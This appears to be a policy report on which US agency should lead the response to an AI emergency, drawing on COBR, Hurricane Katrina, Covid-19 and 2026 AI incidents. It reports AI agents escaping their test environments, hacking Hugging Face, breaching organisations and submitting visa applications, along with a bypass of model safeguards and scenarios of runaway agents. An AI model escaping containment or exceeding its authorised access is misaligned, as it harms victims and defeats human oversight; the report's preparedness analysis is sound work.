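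The AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, has a much larger budget and closer access to its head of government. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, the institute wrote to Burnham in late November that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing its uncertainty. The government says the institute tests models, advises ministers and helps write international standards.

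In an emergency, the institute's staff would probably act as expert advisers. The Cabinet Office asks departments to tell COBR staff about any relevant specialists they have, and it lets people with first-hand expertise attend the meetings. The institute could therefore tell ministers directly what closing the accounts might do, or its scientists could sit on SAGE. Either way, ministers would get better-informed advice than the lead department could give alone, but they would still make the decision.

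The British government has publicised large exercises for other kinds of emergency, though it may have rehearsed an AI emergency in private. Exercise Pegasus rehearsed a pandemic in 2025, and the Cabinet Office is preparing a large home defence exercise for 2027. A House of Lords committee reported in November 2026 that existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time. Government and local plans were not designed for a combination such as an AI-driven cyberattack, interrupted water supplies and a biological hazard, according to London Loves Business' *Britain is dangerously exposed*. The committee wants a Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience and a chief resilience officer with the rank of a ministry's top civil servant, as Raj (2026) reports in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*.

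### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The strongest criticism of the British system comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which the government set up under a retired judge, Baroness Hallett. In July 2024 its first report, the *Module 1 Full Report* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), examined how well the country had prepared. Hallett concluded in her statement on the report that the system for civil emergencies had "failed the citizens of all four nations". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Nobody had properly tested it, and ministers abandoned the thinking behind it when the virus arrived.

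The health ministry was the lead department for pandemics. Hallett found that a single ministry has limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across the government, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospital trusts. A health ministry cannot make the education ministry prepare to close schools, for example. Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister during the pandemic, told the Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health ministry early on (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*).

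In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett recommended abolishing the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies, those that affect every part of government. The Cabinet Office would instead lead preparations, monitor other departments' readiness, help them correct problems and take serious failures to a committee of ministers. The recommendation, as worded in the Inquiry's *About this module*, concerns preparation and resilience and does not settle who should command a response. Americans who cite the Inquiry against naming a lead agency are therefore overstating its findings.

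In January 2025 the government accepted much of the report but would not abolish the role of lead department, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Three months later the Cabinet Office adopted a compromise in the Amber Book. The Cabinet Office now helps the lead department plan for crises that affect the whole system, and takes a leadership role when one occurs. The lead department still deals with the cause and the main effects, for which it usually has the expertise and many of the necessary powers.

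In June 2026, for example, a minister told Parliament that in a national power cut the Cabinet Office would "step in to help lead the response", while each department dealt with the effects in its own area (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government also says it has written operational plans for particular whole-system emergencies, each setting out roles and decision-making.

The compromise could leave accountability unclear. Under the Amber Book, both the lead department's minister and the "Lead Minister", whom the Prime Minister chooses, answer to Parliament for the government's collective response. If they are different people, each could refer MPs' questions to the other. The new arrangement has also not yet been used in an emergency on the scale of Covid-19.

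The Covid-19 pandemic also showed that a crisis room and written procedures do not guarantee that the prime minister will take charge early or that the country will prepare quickly. COBR first met about the virus on 24 January 2020, with the health secretary, Matt Hancock, in the chair. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting on it until 2 March. Britain had the room, the staff and an agreed procedure throughout those five weeks, but its preparations were slow.

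### What would work in Washington

American supporters of a central crisis room admire how COBR meetings end with a decision that binds everyone. These decisions are binding because the Prime Minister chooses the ministers, who share responsibility for government policy and are expected to resign if they cannot support it. Moving work between ministers is also easy, because British laws usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one. Congress usually names the officer, such as the Attorney General or the Secretary of Homeland Security, so an American crisis room could not transfer an Attorney General's legal power to another official.

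The President can still get close to the same result by telling the cabinet that the chair's decisions stand unless he reverses them. The officer with the legal power would have to sign any order, but would usually do so as long as the chair clearly had the President's backing. If the chair were a Senate-confirmed cabinet member instead of a White House adviser, Congress could also expect to question that person afterwards, much as MPs can question a minister.

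Ronald Reagan tried something like this in March 1981, when he put Vice President George H. W. Bush in charge of crisis management. Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, had wanted the role and was furious. Six days after the announcement, a gunman shot Reagan while Bush was on a plane in Texas, and Haig told reporters at the White House that he was "in control here". Reagan had needed no new law to choose a chair, but he chose one without a deputy, and the rivalry he had tried to settle resurfaced within hours of the shooting. An American version of COBR should have a named deputy too.

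A permanent staff would be harder to copy. The COBR staff are career civil servants who stay when the Prime Minister changes, as happened in 2024 and again in 2026. Their predecessor, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, resulted from a review after the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, according to the Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)*. The Cabinet Office has since reorganised the staff but kept the function. Presidents usually choose their own NSC staff, and Trump cut his heavily in 2025. He could set up a career secretariat at any time with officials on loan from CISA, the FBI and CAISI, but his successor could disband it.

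Federalism is another obstacle. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act puts legal duties on local councils and emergency services throughout the country, and requires utilities to cooperate and share information with them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland still run their own health services and water policy, and COBR can only invite their ministers to take part. Congress could not copy all of this by law, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not conscript state officials to carry out a federal programme. In the invented case, the governor could decline to join the call. Congress could probably put similar duties on private utilities and cloud companies, but a President cannot create them by issuing a handbook.

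The table separates what a President could order now from what would need Congress.

| Part of the British system | Could a President copy it without new law? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A public list of emergencies and lead departments, with AI added | Yes | The next President can rewrite it |
| A body that leads until someone names the lead | Yes | Departments must believe the President will back it |
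| Officials' and ministers' meetings on a fixed timetable, with one shared account of events | Yes | The NSC staff is smaller than it was |
| A scientific panel that can meet before a crisis | Mostly | Rules on outside advisers require preparation |
| A chair whose decisions bind departments | In part | Legal powers stay with the officers Congress named |
| A permanent career staff | Yes, within existing budgets | A later President can disband it |
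| Legal duties on utilities to cooperate and share information | No | Congress would have to act, and the Constitution limits what it can ask of states |

The scientific panel would need the most paperwork. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups of outsiders who advise the government to have a charter and give public notice of their meetings, though they can close meetings that deal with classified matters. The government could avoid most of this by using only federal staff, such as the specialists in CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, or by temporarily hiring outside experts. Either arrangement would have to be in place before an emergency.

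The most valuable feature of COBR to copy is probably the temporary lead. A one-page presidential order could say that if no agency clearly leads an AI emergency, a named White House official coordinates the response until the President chooses someone. This would cost almost nothing and take no work away from the FBI or CISA. Its value depends on how much time agencies lose when nobody knows who is in charge, and past American emergencies provide some evidence of this.

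## Does unclear authority delay a response?

The case for naming a lead is largely about speed. Supporters say that agencies argue or wait for one another when nobody knows who is in charge, and that an AI emergency would leave no time for such delays. That is plausible, but a slow response can also have causes unrelated to authority.

In the invented case, the developer's staff find the agents on a Saturday, but the agents might have got out on Wednesday (late detection). The company's lawyers might then hold the news until Sunday (late notice). When somebody calls Washington, the official at CAISI might not know who should take the report (no agreed recipient). CISA and the FBI might argue about which of them decides when to cut the agents off (a dispute over the lead). Or everyone might agree that the President should decide, and he might prefer to wait (unwillingness to act).

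Naming a lead would help with two causes of delay, the missing recipient and the dispute, but would do almost nothing about the other three. It therefore matters how much of the delay in past emergencies came from each cause.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina came ashore on Monday 29 August 2005, and the levees protecting New Orleans failed. The Secretary of Homeland Security formally had the lead under Bush's 2003 directive, and the National Response Plan of December 2004, which preceded the National Response Framework, explained how that lead worked. But the secretary, Michael Chertoff, did not name a principal federal official for the storm until Tuesday evening, when he chose FEMA's director, Michael Brown.

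*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House select committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, argues that Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff should have appointed a principal federal official on the Saturday before the storm hit. He appointed FEMA director Michael Brown three days later. Brown was already running FEMA's response, so an earlier appointment might have changed less than the three-day delay suggests. Brown also preferred to deal directly with the White House, and he later told senators that calling Chertoff would have been a waste of time.

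*Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), for which the Senate's homeland security committee interviewed more than 325 people, has the best evidence of a real dispute. The Justice Department and Homeland Security shared responsibility for law enforcement under the federal response plan, and well after landfall they still had not settled which of them led it. A pointless "turf war" between the two departments distracted some federal officers after they reached New Orleans later that week, but the committee blamed the officers' late arrival mostly on the departments' failure to plan before the storm.

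Other delays were longer and had little to do with authority. On Monday evening a FEMA official saw from a helicopter that a levee had broken and told Brown, while Homeland Security's operations centre was still reporting that the levees seemed to have held. Chertoff said he learned of the breach on Tuesday. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, asked for buses on Monday. Nobody disputed that FEMA should arrange them, but it did not ask the Transportation Department to send them until early Wednesday.

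Blanco and the White House also disagreed about who should command the troops. Late that Friday, the White House asked her to accept a joint command over the National Guard and active-duty troops. She refused on Saturday, and Bush sent active-duty ground troops that day under a separate command. Officials in Washington had debated the question for part of the week, so the dispute may have delayed the deployment by a day or more. Thousands of Guard troops had already arrived, which limits the harm the delay could have done.

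### The Crimson Contagion exercise

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019. It simulated the spread of a new strain of bird flu from China and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The scenario opened 47 days after its first US case, when forecasters expected 586,000 American deaths.

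HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that officials understood HHS's lead role differently, even though two federal plans had already named HHS as the lead and deputies from the departments had confirmed it in an earlier exercise. Some thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led on health and FEMA led on the wider consequences. The players adopted the second reading, and both agencies then sent briefings to the National Security Council, which left people unsure which was official. At a hastily called White House meeting, participants still did not know whether HHS or FEMA was in charge, or which of them would give their agencies tasks. The states did not know where to send information.

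HHS attributed part of the confusion to two conflicting presidential directives. Bush's 2003 directive indicated that Homeland Security should lead, while Obama's 2016 directive let HHS lead but gave it no way to assign work to other agencies or pay for that work.

This is strong evidence that unclear authority causes confusion. It is weaker evidence of delay, because evaluators collected observers' logs and players' comments but did not compare the response with one that had a clearer lead. The most specific delay HHS described was in funding. Without a disaster declaration, it would have to ask Congress for extra money, which can take two months or more and would delay vaccines. HHS also had an interest in concluding that it needed more money and power.

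One small episode suggests that something other than unclear authority can delay a response. On the first day of the exercise, HHS's own regional staff in New England asked how hospitals should ration care. The request reached the department's leadership group, which seems to have been the right place, but nobody had answered it when the exercise ended.

The Government Accountability Office's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that HHS and FEMA officials said they had not been able to fix the problems before Covid-19 arrived.

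### Who led on Covid-19

The first Covid-19 dispute took place inside one department, HHS. On 29 January 2020, a flight carrying Americans from Wuhan landed at March Air Reserve Base in California, where HHS was to quarantine them. A national plan put HHS's Administration for Children and Families (ACF) in charge of bringing citizens home. According to GAO (2021), ACF said it stopped following the plan after HHS lawyers decided that the flights were an evacuation, which fell under the CDC's authority. The CDC said the lawyers never told it about that decision. ACF thought HHS's emergency-preparedness office was in control, but that office said it was supporting ACF.

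A response team reached the base three days after the evacuees, according to Government Executive (2021). The CDC first asked the passengers to stay voluntarily for 72 hours, then ordered a 14-day quarantine on 31 January. GAO concluded that poor coordination had put the passengers, federal staff and nearby communities at risk, although doctors found only three cases among the 808 people flown from Wuhan.

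The three agencies all answered to the same cabinet secretary, and a plan already named a lead. GAO said they disagreed because HHS had not followed its plans or rehearsed them for a pandemic. The disagreement lasted long after the emergency, and in January 2026 GAO was still waiting for proof that the preparedness office agreed with its role.

Leadership of the federal COVID-19 response changed three times in early 2020, according to a majority staff report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). The National Security Council coordinated the response from 14 to 29 January. HHS then led it through a White House task force until 26 February, when Vice President Mike Pence took over. FEMA became the lead agency on 19 March.

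President Trump announced on 13 March that HHS would lead the response, and a federal response plan issued that day also named HHS, though it included an option for FEMA to lead. The last change came abruptly five days later, when Trump and Pence told FEMA's administrator that his agency would lead instead. FEMA's *Initial Assessment Report Key Findings and Recommendations* says that neither its headquarters nor its regions had current plans for that role. FEMA had trouble fitting the task forces it inherited from HHS into its own coordination centre, and officials were confused about who had to approve public messages. Even after the change, FEMA's administrator managed the response together with senior HHS officials, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020).

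FEMA admitted that all this made it less efficient, but it did not estimate how many days it lost. The change of lead may have saved time on one task. FEMA flew medical supplies in from abroad in about five days, compared with 30 to 45 days by sea. HHS might have arranged similar flights, so not all of the time saved can be attributed to FEMA's appointment.

Two other delays were probably more important. Faulty test kits, which the CDC sent out in early February, delayed testing in many state laboratories, and the Food and Drug Administration did not let other laboratories use their own tests more freely until 29 February. The White House did not issue national advice on social distancing until 16 March, although Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, had warned on 25 February that the virus would spread and might severely disrupt daily life. That second delay depended mainly on the President's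 willingness to act, because he could have issued the advice at any time, whichever agency was leading.

GAO also examined 19 reports on biological exercises and real outbreaks between 2009 and 2019, and found 155 problems that involved more than one department. The largest group, 54 problems, concerned coordinating operations and resources, and another 52 concerned handling information. GAO chose the reports by judgement and warned that the results do not apply to all such reports. The coordination group includes both unclear roles and supply shortages, so the count cannot show how often a dispute over who should lead was to blame.

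### The AI incidents of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has the fullest public timeline of any AI incident. Hugging Face says the hacking took place between 9 and 13 July, after the agents had been roaming the internet for more than four days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's staff ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That would mean they detected it around 11 July.

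Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were its own. Hugging Face took about two days to notice the break-in, law enforcement heard within a week of it, and the public learned where the agents came from twelve days after it.

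OpenAI could have shortened the delay more than any agency. It had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents were still finding weaknesses in their own test environment. The company's technical report in August included a plan to centralise its incident response, so OpenAI may not have had one clear place to send internal warnings either.

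OpenAI's July statement, including its later updates, describes work with Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. It doesn't mention OpenAI notifying a government body, though the company may have done so. It also doesn't mention a federal agency taking charge.

None of the known delay therefore came from a dispute between agencies, but some of it may have come from the lack of an agreed office to receive reports. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, and only a few companies were likely to be testing agents capable of the attack. An office that received every such report could have called each of those companies the same day and asked them to check their logs. Nobody has shown that the authorities did this, or that OpenAI could have answered quickly. Still, clear responsibility could realistically have saved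 up to five days this way.

Other incidents took longer to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer, and the Associated Press reported the company's disclosure in late September. If Jay Clayton's account is accurate, officials acted quickly once they learned that Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications.

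The main problems in these incidents so far have been late detection and late notice. None of them forced several agencies to make a joint decision within hours, so a serious dispute over who should lead was very unlikely. They therefore don't show how the FBI and CISA would behave if AI agents were loose in a water utility.

### A 24-hour reporting rule

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed a law aimed at several of these delays. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument based on test results that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the case might claim that the model cannot help someone without hacking skills attack the electricity grid.

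Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident, through a phone line or inbox that officials monitor day and night. If necessary, the agency would then coordinate companies and other agencies to contain the threat. Later it could investigate the cause and order developers to improve their safeguards.

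The deadlines come from other dangerous industries. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if certain organisms escape. Airlines must report accidents immediately. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on how severe the event is. An AI rule would do better to copy the nuclear deadlines, since 24 hours is too long for runaway AI agents.

Ortega's proposal covers only models that a company has released to the public. It would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which the company was testing internally, and it would not cover the unreleased model in the invented scenario. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use, and after July 2026 that extension looks essential.

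The proposal also counts the reporting deadline from discovery, but does not say how hard a company must look. Suppose the rule had covered internal tests in July. It might have saved more than a week if discovery meant the first sign that OpenAI's agents had left their test environment, but very little time if it meant the moment when OpenAI matched its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A company would prefer the later date. A law could remove the choice by making any unauthorised exit from a test environment reportable, even if staff did not know where the agents had gone.

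Ortega does not say which agency should receive the reports. A statute would have to choose one, and Congress would face the same rivalry between the FBI and CISA that it faced over cyber reports.

| Cause of delay | Example | Would a named lead help? | Would Ortega's rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | OpenAI's agents were on the internet for days | No | No, because the deadline starts at discovery |
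| Late notice | OpenAI identified its agents five days after Hugging Face's announcement | Slightly, if the company knew whom to call | Yes, if it covered internal tests |
| No agreed recipient | States in Crimson Contagion did not know where to report | Yes | Yes |
| Dispute over the lead | Justice and Homeland Security in New Orleans | Yes, if the agencies accept it | Partly, because one agency would coordinate containment |
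| Unwillingness to act | Three weeks between the CDC's warning and national advice | No | No |

### When overlap helps

Some people doubt that a single clear lead is desirable. Martin Landau, a political scientist, made the general case for duplication and overlap in government in a 1969 article. If two agencies each miss a warning one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. Cutting the second agency to reduce waste would make a missed warning ten times as likely.

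The two agencies' mistakes may well be related in an AI emergency, because both would depend on the developer's logs. If so, two agencies would be little better than one. In the Hugging Face attack, the second check came from the victim, whose staff stopped the attack before OpenAI had publicly connected it to its own models. That suggests the most useful overlap may be between companies and the government, rather than between two federal offices.

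Overlap also affects noticing a danger and acting on it differently. If either of two agencies can raise the alarm, the government will probably hear about more real threats and more false ones. If both have to agree before anyone cuts off the AI agents, the response will be slower, but fewer shutdowns will be mistaken. If either can act alone, the response will be fastest, but CISA will sometimes destroy a trail the FBI was following.

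The third arrangement worked well for the Coast Guard during Hurricane Katrina. Its crews rescued more than 33,000 people, largely because they did not wait for FEMA to tell them what to do. They could work independently because a rooftop rescue by helicopter rarely interferes with another agency's work. Shutting down one group of AI agents, by contrast, might alert the others, so Katrina is a better precedent for helping the utility than for containing the model.

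A clear lead can also be wrong or slow. For most of February 2020, public-health laboratories relied on the CDC's test, and when it failed, no approved alternative was ready. The NRC's evacuation advice at Three Mile Island was wrong despite its expertise. Soviet officials had a strict chain of command at Chernobyl and still took 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. Britain's preparations for Covid-19 were slow even though it had COBR, its central crisis committee.

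Supporters of a single lead can answer that naming one doesn't exclude other views, since the lead could be required to hear a second opinion within a time limit. They can also cite Ortega's example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed American airspace within about an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. The agency had undisputed authority over the airspace, and its controllers could speak to pilots directly. No federal agency has a comparable link to cloud servers, so the example supports clear authority only when the lead also has the practical means to use it.

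### How to test the claim

Reviews of past emergencies cannot settle the question, because each describes a single response and nobody knows how fast it would have been with a clearer lead. Timed exercises could test this by giving the same scenario, such as the invented case, to many small teams of duty officers from the FBI, CISA, CAISI and the other agencies. Half the teams would have a one-page order naming a lead, and the others would work under the present rules.

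Observers would record the time from the first report to the first joint call, from that call to an agreed account of events, and from that account to a decision that reaches the cloud company. Outside judges would grade the decisions without knowing which rules each team had followed. Waiting should be the right choice in some versions, so that the exercise doesn't reward speed alone. A few runs should start without warning on a weekend, because an exercise that begins with the team already assembled can't test whether its members can be reached.

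A dozen runs in each group could detect a difference of several hours but probably not one of 20 minutes. The players would know that no real careers or water supplies were at stake, so they might argue less than in an emergency. Even so, the exercises would cost far less than Crimson Contagion, which activated more than 35 operations centres and had no second group for comparison.

A public review of one real incident would fill a different gap, and the attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their account stops three days before Hugging Face told the public and eight days before OpenAI did. The events that matter most for choosing a lead agency came after 13 July.

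A reviewer would need OpenAI's internal messages and the government's records, and so would probably need the power to demand documents. The reviewer would ask when the complaint reached investigators, which other agencies heard about it, whether anyone contacted the developers, and when somebody at OpenAI first suspected the company's own agents.

The case for naming a lead would be much stronger if the complaint sat in one office for days because nobody knew who handled AI incidents. But if investigators passed it on within the hour and OpenAI had not looked at its logs, better monitoring by developers would save more time than any change in Washington.

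## Does the lead agency need legal powers of its own?

Suppose that by Saturday afternoon in the invented case, the FBI and CISA agree to cut off the AI agents. The lead agency asks the two American cloud companies to close the accounts, but both still want a legal order before they touch a customer's servers. If the lead can only convene the other agencies, it has to find someone who can issue that order. Some people think the lead should have that power itself. Others think the government already has most of the powers it needs, spread among several departments, and that the lead only has to know whom to ask.

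### Who can compel whom

The President's broadest emergency power over business comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once he has declared an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have a property interest. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. The other powers in the table come from separate statutes, and Congress wrote most of them long before AI became a security concern.

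| Power | Who holds it | What it could do | How fast | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | President; Treasury runs most sanctions | Make a cloud provider freeze a foreign customer's account | Hours, if a declared emergency already covers the threat | The threat must come largely from abroad, and a foreigner must have an interest in the property |
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act of 2018) | Commerce | Make a developer get a licence before sharing a model with foreigners | Hours, by letter to one company | Does not cover Americans using a model at home |
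| Defense Production Act of 1950 | President, who has delegated it to several departments | Make a company put government orders first or supply information | Days to weeks | Meant for obtaining supplies; Congress must renew most of it every few years |
| Emergency directives | Homeland Security, through CISA | Make a civilian federal agency disconnect a system | Hours | No power over companies, states, or military and intelligence networks |
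| Warrants and court orders | A judge, at the request of the FBI and Justice Department | Make a provider hand over records; let the FBI seize or disable accounts | Hours for a warrant, longer for a contested order | A warrant needs evidence of a crime; little force abroad |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 | President | Close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire networks in a war or threat of war | Hours after a proclamation | May not cover data centres |
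| Military cyber operations | Defence department, through Cyber Command, with the President's authority | Disable servers abroad without the owner's help | Hours if Cyber Command already has access, otherwise perhaps weeks | May violate another country's sovereignty; not for networks at home |

No candidate for the lead holds all these powers. The President comes closest, but he needs a judge to issue a warrant. The NSC staff have no authority to give orders, and the Director of National Intelligence holds none of the powers in the table. Homeland Security can give orders to federal agencies but not to cloud companies. Commerce can stop a developer from serving foreigners, although its agreements with developers through CAISI are voluntary.

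The response to the invented case would therefore depend on several officials. CISA could order the federal department to disconnect, if it hadn't already done so. For the American cloud accounts, the FBI could ask a magistrate judge for a warrant by telephone, but would have to show probable cause that the accounts held evidence of a crime or had been used to commit one. On Saturday the developer still suspects theft, which may be enough. The argument for a warrant would weaken if the agents turned out to have escaped by themselves, because software cannot commit a crime. A court can also order an outside company to help carry out a warrant, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). To deal with the foreign servers, the government would need either the host country's cooperation or Cyber Command.

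### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

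The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and would not explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the practical effect a "global kill switch".

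Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. One was a section of the 2018 Act that provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce can impose this requirement by private letter to one company, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

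The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to let the government test future models before release.

Although Lutnick signed the letter, several officials shaped the decision. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Bessent, then-National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House aides took part in the talks with Anthropic. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls since before Fable came out. Bessent had led the response to Mythos since April, apparently more because people trusted him than because he had any power over AI companies. Axios' *Inside the White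 House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source who said the private sector and infrastructure operators saw him as "a sober actor".

This supports the view that a lead can borrow powers. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's call, even though, as Horizon points out, neither of Trump's June directives on AI had given the Bureau of Industry and Security a task. But Commerce, which held the power, also became hard to do without, because Anthropic needed its letters to restore access no matter who led the talks.

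Relying on a power that wasn't written for AI also distorted the response. Because the power applied to foreigners, Lutnick's letter covered some of the Anthropic researchers who would have to fix the problem, but left Americans who might misuse the model free to use it. A power written for AI could have targeted the weakness directly. This case was also much easier to handle than a runaway model would be, because Anthropic knew where its models were running and could switch them off.

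### Whether the order was legal

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. Its lawyers dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The main dispute is whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had a plausible framework. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. Controls on the model's weights would be easier to defend, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. He thought a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate,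 and the two sides disagreed about whether they were. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly but had never sent one this broad.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the order. The rule on foreigners inside the United States applies when somebody "releases" technology to them, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A user of Fable sees its answers but never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival might use those answers to train a copy, which is called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

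The Mayer Brown analysis cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. All three were still on Commerce's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The critics have the stronger argument on remote use, because Commerce would have to explain why its own published advice was wrong. The government would have a stronger case if a developer tried to send the weights abroad. Still, within five hours Anthropic obeyed an order that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called "on very shaky legal ground". Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. A company with hundreds of millions of customers may comply with an order before contesting it,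 so even one of doubtful legality can be effective for a few weeks.

### Ordering a shutdown at home

Even if a court had upheld Lutnick's letter, it would not have given the government a general power to shut down a model. An American who uses an American model at home exports nothing, and a company able to verify nationality could have kept Fable running for Americans. An export licence would also do little about runaway agents on accounts the developer doesn't control.

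Government lawyers could try other powers in the table, but none clearly fits. IEEPA might work if a foreign state had stolen the model. It would be a much weaker basis for action if the agents had escaped by themselves onto American servers, and it bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act lets the President allocate "services and facilities" for national defence, so a lawyer might argue that he could direct a data centre's capacity away from a dangerous model, but that would be a novel use of a law about getting things made. Section 706 lets the President close wire networks only in a war or threat of war, and opponents would say that a data centre running a model is not a communications network.

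Courts have stopped Presidents from using emergency powers they did not have. In April 1952 President Truman told his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. In February 2026 the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs.

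Defenders of presidential power can answer that an escaped AI model threatens the country itself, which the President has a constitutional duty to defend, and that judges might well wait to rule until the danger had passed. They may be right about the first few days. But a cloud company's lawyers would have to decide quickly whether obeying an emergency order exposed the company to lawsuits, and a clear statute would make that decision easier.

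Cutting off a rogue AI's electricity is not a good alternative. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. If companies refused to act, the researchers expect that the realistic option would be to go to court. Officials might also struggle to find where the AI was running, and backup generators might keep it going, as they did for data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed.

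### Giving the lead its own powers

Supporters of giving the lead agency its own legal powers want one official who can both make a decision and enforce it. They can cite the NRC, which leads the response to an emergency at a civilian reactor and can also order the operator to shut it down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Congress could also question that one official later if a shutdown order came too late or seemed unnecessary.

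Having such a power might also help the lead agency convene companies. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners. A person familiar with the episode told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." But supporters of CAISI's voluntary agreements warn that fear can also make companies say less.

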